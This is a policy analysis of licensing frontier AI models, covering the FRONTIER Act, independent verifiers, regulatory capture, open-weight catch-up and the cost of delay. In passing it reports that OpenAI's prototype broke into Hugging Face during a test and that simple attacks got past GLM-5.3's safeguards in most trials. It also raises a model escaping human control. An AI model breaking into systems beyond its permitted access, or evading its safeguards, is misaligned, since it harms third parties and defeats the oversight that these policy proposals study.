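The same two officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, now have a large say in the centre's work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and work under them. The administration has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Testers who answer to the president's advisers would find it hard to resist political pressure over a particular company's model.

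Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. A House bill would make it permanent with $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act authorised that larger sum for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft also let CAISI charge fees and pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Congress would still have had to approve the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending.

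The FRONTIER Act, which replaced that draft in July, drops all of this. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in one line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget or special pay, and the only fee it allows covers the cost of registering developers. Yet within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to write rules for safety plans, private verifiers and modified models, and set up a confidential channel for incident reports.

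Critics reasonably say that the bill barely creates the office it relies on. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work, and they could keep releasing models in the meantime. If the office never licensed such a verifier, the duty would never begin.

### Three ways to organise the checks

The government can test models itself, as AISI does. It can license private bodies, which the FRONTIER Act calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess developers. Or it can let each developer choose an ordinary auditor, as the six companies in the White House accord have promised to do by the end of December.

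An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. An IVO would also have to judge whether the plan is good enough, which takes much more expertise. The table uses the July FRONTIER Act for the two private designs, since it includes both.

| | Government testers | Licensed IVOs | Developer's own auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The developer | The developer |
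| Who chooses the tester? | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
| Who sets the standard? | The government | Congress sets the goal; the IVO proposes methods and the government approves them | The developer, above a federal minimum |
| Who sees the model? | Officials | The IVO and its subcontractors | The auditor, under the developer's security rules |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Officials, to their superiors and Congress | The IVO can lose its licence but is mostly immune from lawsuits | The auditor, through its reputation and ordinary lawsuits |

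The immunity is very broad. If an IVO missed a danger and people died, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". A company that lost a billion dollars in the same disaster could not sue the IVO at all. Small firms could probably never insure against a catastrophe, so few might apply for a licence without this protection. But the immunity leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for bad work.

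### Why supporters want a market

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of IVOs, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2023. The government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of meeting them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that Congress should not simply give CAISI more money, because the tests that would show a model to be safe do not exist yet. Much of the best independent research comes from small groups such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A compulsory market would give these groups customers and a right of access, and attract investors and researchers to the field.

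Pay is another reason to use private verifiers. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in the private sector. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects IVOs to attract former engineers from AI companies and staff from public safety institutes. He also expects competition to reward good work, since each verifier would build a record that clients could compare. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, says competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law, while one public standard applies to them all.

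The argument about pay is strong, but the one about new tests is weaker than it looks. A private security firm helped AISI with Zero Energy, so a public office can buy outside expertise and still make the judgement itself.

There may also be little competition. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about five frontier laboratories. If that count is right, a verifier that lost one client could lose about a fifth of the market. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by requiring the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report annually on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

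### When the client pays

King writes that no developer would want a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer that wants a report that lets it launch on time might also avoid a verifier known for finding problems, even though the public wants a strict one.

Financial auditing has long had this problem, because companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards and inspects a selection of each firm's audits.

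*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reports that the board has helped without solving the problem. Research has found that its inspections improved audits in the United States and abroad. Yet two decades after it began, the board expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022. A deficient audit is one in which the auditor gathered too little evidence, and the board deliberately inspects some of the riskier audits, so the figure does not mean that 40% of companies published false accounts. It still suggests that many auditors cut corners even when an inspector may check their work.

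Guha and colleagues also describe early examples from AI. HireVue, which sells hiring software, said its product had passed a civil rights audit, but it appears to have severely limited the audit's scope. People who wanted to read the results had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Another hiring company, Pymetrics, framed the questions its "neutral" auditors asked.

The FRONTIER Act would guard against such practices. An IVO would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any important limit on the IVO's access. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had warned of the weakness and recommended an adequate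 fix. Ordinary auditors could not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on their findings.

A developer could still replace a strict verifier the following year, and the threat of losing their licence may deter verifiers less than it seems. Disasters are rare, so a careless verifier can keep a clean record for a long time. If its carelessness added a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Regulators may also hesitate to close one of only two or three verifiers. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms, and losing another would have made it hard for big companies to find an auditor.

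Changing who pays the verifiers would address the cause more directly. Guha and colleagues cite a randomised trial among polluting factories in India, in which auditors reported more truthfully when a central fund, rather than the factories, paid them. The trial also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the change in who paid may not explain all of the improvement. A law for frontier AI could combine these measures by having developers pay into a fund, the government assign a verifier to each developer, and public testers repeat a sample of the verifiers' work.

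### Two forms of regulatory capture

Government testers have no paying client to please, but they can still come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. In frontier AI, leading companies could shape rules that keep rivals out, or the agency could come to depend on those companies for information.

Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly prone to regulatory capture. They cite research linking political spending by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licences in health care. Auditing rules can also serve private interests. Pymetrics created a free audit tool, then hired a political strategy firm to lobby for the New York City law that requires audits of hiring software.

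A frontier licence could favour large developers because they can spread its cost over more spending. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, while the smallest in the middle tier would spend about $330 million. If compliance cost each of them $20 million a year, that would equal 0.6% of the larger company's AI spending and 6% of the smaller one's. A delay would also hurt a newcomer more, because an established company can sell its older models while it waits.

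For this reason, many people were suspicious when the industry called for licences in 2023. That suspicion is harder to justify now that OpenAI and Anthropic leave licences out of their proposals, though both companies may still prefer weaker rules that they helped to write.

Governments already depend on companies' knowledge. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go to work in government, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. AISI's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

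A tester that needs a company's consent to see its next model, as AISI does, has an incentive to be tactful about the current one. This does not show that AISI has been lenient, and its reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have been unflattering. A legal right of access would remove the incentive, even in a country that did not require licences.

Guha and colleagues also doubt that a public agency could do the work. It would have to set standards for models with no single purpose, decide when an update needs a new licence, and stop companies from evading the rules. They say proposals for the government to enforce AI audits are unrealistic without big changes in its workforce. Much of their objection is about the volume of work, because they had in mind rules that could cover AI systems across the economy. It applies less to a regime limited to a few developers and catastrophic harms.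 An office of AISI's size could manage even the 70 or so new models a year above 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI forecasts, though CAISI probably could not at its present size.

### Deadlines, fees and revolving doors

A fixed deadline stops a regulator from favouring one company by delaying another's application. The FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed in return to meet deadlines. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, but researchers found that the agency may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence, as Guha and colleagues note.

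Instead of treating a missed deadline as approval, a legislature could make the regulator refund the fee and explain the delay in writing. The model would stay off the market, but the regulator would lose the fee and the delay would become public.

Fees could also pay for the regulator. If five leading laboratories split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year. A fee proportional to AI spending would be fairer to smaller developers than a flat one. The law should set the amount and require payment whatever the agency decides, so that no company could threaten to withhold its money after being refused a licence.

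The movement of staff between AI companies and their regulator is harder to manage, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty", which would bring in current knowledge but also officials who expect to return to the industry soon. A long ban on returning would deter many of them. A narrower rule could require officials to sell their shares in AI companies, stay away from their former employers' applications, and wait a year before joining any company whose models they had assessed. Because there are so few leading laboratories, the one-year wait could rule out nearly every obvious employer, and the government might have to keep paying officials until it ends.

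## Safety against the spread of AI

While a regulator reviews a model, people who would have used it well can't use it. Opponents of licensing often call this lost diffusion, but "diffusion" covers three things that a law can affect very differently. Adoption means that ordinary people and firms start using AI, as when a clinic uses it to draft patients' letters. Access means that researchers and rival companies obtain models to study or build on. Proliferation means that a dangerous ability reaches people who would misuse it.

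A licence before release makes the clinic, the rival and the hacker all wait for the same model, but the wait holds back the hacker more than the clinic. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption is slow whatever the law says, because organisations have to rearrange their work around a new tool, as factories once did for electricity. They add in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can skip this process. A one-month review therefore matters little to a clinic that needs two years to change its procedures, but it delays a hacker by the full month. This difference favours a short review, but it also means that a hospital's security staff will probably be slower than the hacker to use a new model.

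Regulation can also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licensing, call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". They point out that small drones spread rapidly in the United States after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. Hospitals and banks might likewise be more willing to buy a model that an official had approved.

### What wide access is worth

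The first argument against licensing is that wide access to AI has benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. These models are far too small to need a frontier licence, but licensing would affect firms that run the largest open-weight models to save money or keep their data in-house. In September 2026 Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price.

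Opponents also argue that wide access makes society safer. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, argues that most people are not criminals, and that experts in hacking and biological weapons could find and counter more threats if they all had the full model than if only a few companies' staff did. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of automated tools that anyone can download, which have for years been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Defenders have gained the most from these tools, partly because they can examine their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can.

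The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the selected defenders who received Anthropic's Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until users have installed the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Mozilla publishes fixes for Firefox shortly before it delivers them to users. The model used those fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, and such an attack required only $1,000 of computing. Many hospitals and power companies update their systems much more slowly than Firefox does, so they would be exposed for longer.

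This argument is harder to apply to biology, because no software update can protect the public against a new virus. Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the physical steps that an attacker still has to take, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of licensing can agree and still want to hold back a dangerous model until the screening works.

### Who gains power from a licence

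Howard's main objection is that licensing would concentrate power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore end up allowing the public only a narrow, filtered service, while the developer's staff keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those staff will have a huge advantage over everyone else, including the government. People who want the same power will steal the weights, train their own model or try to take control of the companies and the licensing board. Howard thinks the board could become the most powerful group in the world.

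Kapoor and Narayanan raised more everyday dangers in their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. If thousands of applications rely on the same few models, one security flaw exposes them all. If employers all screen applicants with the same model, one error may get an applicant turned down everywhere. A handful of providers would also greatly influence which opinions their users encounter.

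Officials could also abuse the power to approve models. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government might begin by asking for proof that a model will not help build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel proposes that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release.

Supporters of licensing can answer that the cost of training already restricts the frontier to a few companies, and that a licence limited to the frontier would leave everyone else alone. Howard's fear of insiders is a reason to supervise what companies do with unreleased models, which a licence for internal use would allow. Howard would rather regulate uses, particularly high-risk ones, and make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, arguing that developing a model harms nobody until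 someone uses it. But OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had built it into any product. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and security, argues that regulators need not choose between regulating models and regulating uses. Aviation regulators, for example, approve each new aircraft design and also decide who may fly the planes and how airlines must maintain them.

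The risk of political abuse is harder to dismiss, since officials can exploit a lawful approval power as well as an informal one. Critics of the 2026 review want published criteria and quick court review, which would limit abuse but would also make the regulator slower to act on secret intelligence.

### How quickly open models catch up

Opponents also say that dangerous abilities will spread with or without licensing. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that malicious developers can ignore a licensing law and that they, too, can afford to train a capable model. Training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They wrote that licensing the largest models would "at most, buy a few years of time", and that governments would need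 increasingly intrusive surveillance to keep enforcing the restriction.

The claim that people would ignore licensing seems to contradict the complaint that it concentrates power, since a rule that nobody obeys cannot create a monopoly. Both could still be true if start-ups obeyed the law while criminals and foreign governments did not, which would be the worst result for safety and competition.

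Closed models now lead open-weight models by much less than a few years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the day when a public closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Open models were further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares GLM-5.3, the best open model at the time, with earlier closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported this result on 23 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap may have narrowed since.

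| Ability compared | Date | How far the best open model was behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Length of task a model can finish | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |

These figures compare only models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally good private models earlier, which would make their real lead longer. Regulators could use some of that extra time if licensing let them examine models during training or internal use, but not if their review began only when a company applied to release a model.

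### Open weights and foreign developers

Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate through licensing, because nobody can recall them after release and so the regulator has to make the right decision beforehand. But websites can delete their copies, which is a real obstacle for casual criminals according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

A foreign developer does not have to apply for an American licence. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but Ament and colleagues' experiment with Firefox independently confirms that GLM-5.3 can be dangerous.

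The US government could forbid Americans to host or use such models. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would mostly restrict people who obey the law, including defenders such as Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model against the July attack. Anyone abroad could still download the weights.

Refusing a licence to an American open model may also achieve little if a better foreign one is already available. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, below Kimi's 337. Unless Ergo has a dangerous skill that Kimi lacks, blocking its release would not have kept any capability from attackers, and it would have left American firms more dependent on a Chinese model.

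Whether withholding a model helps depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. A state agency can steal weights, copy a model by distillation or use a foreign one, which a small charity that maintains security software usually can't do. Suppose that well-resourced attackers take six months on average to get an equivalent model and defenders take two years, with each group's chance of success constant over time. After a year, 86% of those attackers would have one, but only 39% of the defenders. The remaining 61% of defenders and 14% of attackers would still lack a model that immediate release would have given them.

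Even so, if the model were five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, release would add slightly more to attack than to defence. Release also gives opportunists almost all of the model's dangerous ability at once, because they have few other ways to get the model. Commey points out that even removable safeguards can deter some of them. A licence could therefore require reasonable safeguards on open weights, even though they would not stop an expert.

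A sensible rule would compare each open-weight model with those people can already download. If the model is clearly better at a dangerous skill, the regulator should examine it closely before publication. Otherwise, a long review would prevent little harm.

### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that dangerous abilities will spread but still sees a role for governments. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) argues that the frontier gets more expensive to reach over time, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can track the few developers at the frontier, but to stop novices from getting a model that can help them make smallpox, it has to deal with a growing number of people who could train or run one. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium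 every year, until officials had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability at the frontier and its wide availability. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do, so power companies can repair their systems and health agencies can stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats such preparation as a complement to restrictions on what models can do, because each covers some of the other's failures.

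A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability or by recognising sooner that the ability is coming. Tests of unfinished models can give this earlier notice, so a licensing office could be useful even if it never refused an application, provided that it warned the people who had to prepare. If tests showed that a model could attack water companies, for example, the office would need to tell those companies.

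The buffer before other developers catch up can be short. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable to Mythos Preview at building attacks, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The selected defenders found thousands of flaws in that time, but a hospital cannot replace its old computers in four months.

Toner acknowledges that a buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast or several new threats arrive at once. The idea also applies only to people misusing AI. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to a model that escaped human control, so the case for restricting such a model does not depend on how soon a rival could copy it.

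Kapoor and Narayanan have moved closer to this view. In 2026 they estimated that publicly available abilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months", and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time. They still oppose restrictions meant to hold back the spread of AI indefinitely. They would rather spend money on resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks), and suggest paying experts to find flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that the federal government has been poor at such work. A licence cannot make up for that failure, because a delay of a few months helps only if someone uses the time to prepare.

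### What a month of delay costs

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth its delay:

fall in the chance of disaster × size of the loss > monthly benefit × months of delay

In the discussion of liability, an invented developer reduced the expected harm by $450 million by cutting the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Suppose a review would achieve the same reduction but delay the release of a model worth $300 million a month to its users. A one-month review would be worthwhile, but one longer than six weeks would not.

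The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last two rows, the model's danger is spread evenly over two years, and after six months a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model that nobody has reviewed.

| Assumption | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $450 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Review takes three months | $450 million | $900 million | No |
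| Chance of disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and falls tenfold | $45 million | $300 million | No |
| Possible damage is $5 trillion | $4.5 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| Foreign model arrives after six months | $113 million | $300 million | No |
| Foreign model arrives, but the review's warning lets defenders halve the later harm | $300 million | $300 million | Breaks even |

The chance and size of a disaster matter most, because reasonable people can disagree about them by a factor of ten or more but are unlikely to disagree that much about the length of a review. A foreign copy removes three quarters of the benefit, but good preparation can restore much of it.

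The monthly benefit is also smaller than it may seem, because it is only the new model's advantage over what people can already use. If a free model is three months behind, a firm that must wait a month for the best one loses little. The short lag therefore weakens both sides' arguments, since it reduces both the harm a licence can prevent and the benefit it delays.

Choosing the right models to review helps more than reviewing them faster. Suppose the developer is one of ten with models of equal value, and only one of the ten models is dangerous, with a 1 in 100 chance of causing the disaster. Reviewing all ten would cost $3 billion in delay and avoid $4.5 billion of expected harm. If a quick test could identify the dangerous model, reviewing only that one would avoid the same harm for $300 million.

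Narayanan and Kapoor object to this way of reasoning. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that vary enormously. They also think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that others can reasonably reject. The lack of good probabilities is a strong reason not to trust any single result from such a formula. It isn't a reason to release models, however, because a government that lets every model through is also betting that disaster is unlikely.

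Commey's more elaborate model reinforces this caution. It compares controlled access, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% and controlled access in 18%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, the two were nearly level, at 33% and 32%. These shares depend on which assumptions the model includes, so they do not measure how likely a policy is to be right.

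### Staged release, exemptions and deadlines

Several compromises try to keep most of a licence's safety benefit at a lower cost. Staged release gives a model to trusted defenders before the public. It protects them only if they put their defences in place before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent model. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this:

chance = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × t))

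Here *t* is the length of the early access in years, *d* is the rate at which defenders finish their work, and *a* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. Someone who takes six months on average has a rate of two a year.

If defenders and attackers both take six months on average, 30 days of early access gives the defenders a 14% chance of being ready in time. Six months of early access would raise it to 43%. But if defenders needed only one month on average, 30 days would give them a 59% chance. Funding the installation of fixes could therefore help more than extending early access. The formula describes one typical defender, so it doesn't cover organisations left off the list of trusted partners, such as a small water company.

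Exempting small developers addresses the complaint that licensing entrenches large ones. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the institute and Encode Justice, another campaign group, support a tiered system. Such a system could spare small firms most of the paperwork, but it should not exempt a model that its developer knows to be dangerous. A start-up that publishes the weights of a model skilled at hacking can do as much harm as a giant company. The government could test such models free of charge, though the start-up would still lose time.

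Automatic approval after a deadline limits delay and makes it predictable, but it means the government must act in time to block a release. This is usually a good trade-off for a hosted model, provided that the government has the power to halt the model later. If publishing a model's weights would give anyone a new dangerous ability, a missed deadline could be an irreversible mistake. A law could therefore let hosted access begin automatically after 30 days but require explicit approval before the developer published the weights of such a model.

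### Users outside the United States

The American restrictions of June 2026 gave foreign users reason to doubt that they could rely on American models. The order against Anthropic made no exception for allies, and the first organisations to regain access were all American. In international companies, staff in the United States might not have been allowed to share the tools with foreign colleagues in the same office. HSF Kramer advised businesses to review their contracts and plan for the sudden loss of an essential model. It also noted that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. Foreign users may therefore have to give up some privacy if future restrictions are to be more selective.

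In India, Reddy wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the uncertainty over who would get the best models gave countries a further reason to think about AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI they depend on.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes European governments' long-standing reluctance to depend on closed foreign models that they cannot inspect and that a vendor can withdraw at will. Such concerns helped the French open-weight developer Mistral AI reach a $14 billion valuation in September 2025, in a funding round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Germany's Aleph Alpha designed its models so that government clients could keep their data in their own country and audit the weights.

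A foreign ministry or hospital that downloads an open-weight model no longer has to worry that the US government will cut off its access. But it also gives up the developer's monitoring and emergency fixes, and the strongest models it can download are Chinese. An American licence that cut off allies without warning could therefore move users to models that an American regulator can't supervise. To avoid this, a licensing law could promise allied users the same notice and release dates as Americans, and let allied testing offices examine a model during the review.
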